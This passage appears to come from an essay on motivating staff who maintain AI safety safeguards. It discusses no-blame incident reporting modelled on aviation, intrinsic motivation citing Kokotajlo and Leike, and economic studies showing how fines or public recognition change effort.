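- it did not involve a crime or an accident
- the FAA has not found him in violation of its rules in the past five years

The system reduces *D* in the formula for hiding a breach almost to zero for honest mistakes, so even a small punishment for hiding is enough to deter it. It also reduces the penalty for carelessness, but pilots still have a reason to be careful because they may die in a crash. A safeguard engineer has no such stake in the safety of the model. An AI company that forgave every reported mistake would depend more on its staff's conscience and professional pride, or need to reward good work in some other way.

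A similar system for AI would be most useful for near misses, such as a filter that someone switched off by accident and restored before anyone exploited the gap. Other companies could then check for the same fault. Reports would need enough detail to help those companies without giving attackers instructions. This is harder than in aviation, where few if any readers are looking for ways to make planes crash.

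### Staff who already care

The argument from asymmetric stakes assumes that a guard tries only as hard as his pay and penalties justify. Many people who work on AI safety took the job because they believe that AI could do enormous harm. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign its exit agreement in 2024, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Few employees would go that far, but someone like him may care about the social loss almost as if it were personal, and would then try much harder than pay and penalties alone would justify.

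Penalties can weaken this kind of motivation. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. But the fine was small, and a severe one might have worked. A safeguard engineer who loses a small part of a bonus for each jailbreak might come to see jailbreaks as routine and the deduction as payment for them.

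Other rewards can strengthen conviction. In *No Margin, No Mission?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014) studied hairdressers in Zambia who sold condoms for a health charity. Those who received stars on a public display for each sale sold about twice as many as those who earned money from sales or received nothing. The stars had the greatest effect on hairdressers who cared most about the cause. Condom sales are much easier to count than prevented jailbreaks, but the result suggests that public recognition for finding a serious flaw could motivate committed staff without making the work feel like a transaction.

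Staff who care deeply about preventing a catastrophe may still defend too much or too little. They may block too many harmless requests from biologists and programmers. They may also resign if they think managers are ignoring the danger, which leaves the work to people who care less. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024 and said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". A bonus would probably not have kept him, but more computing power and staff for his team might have.
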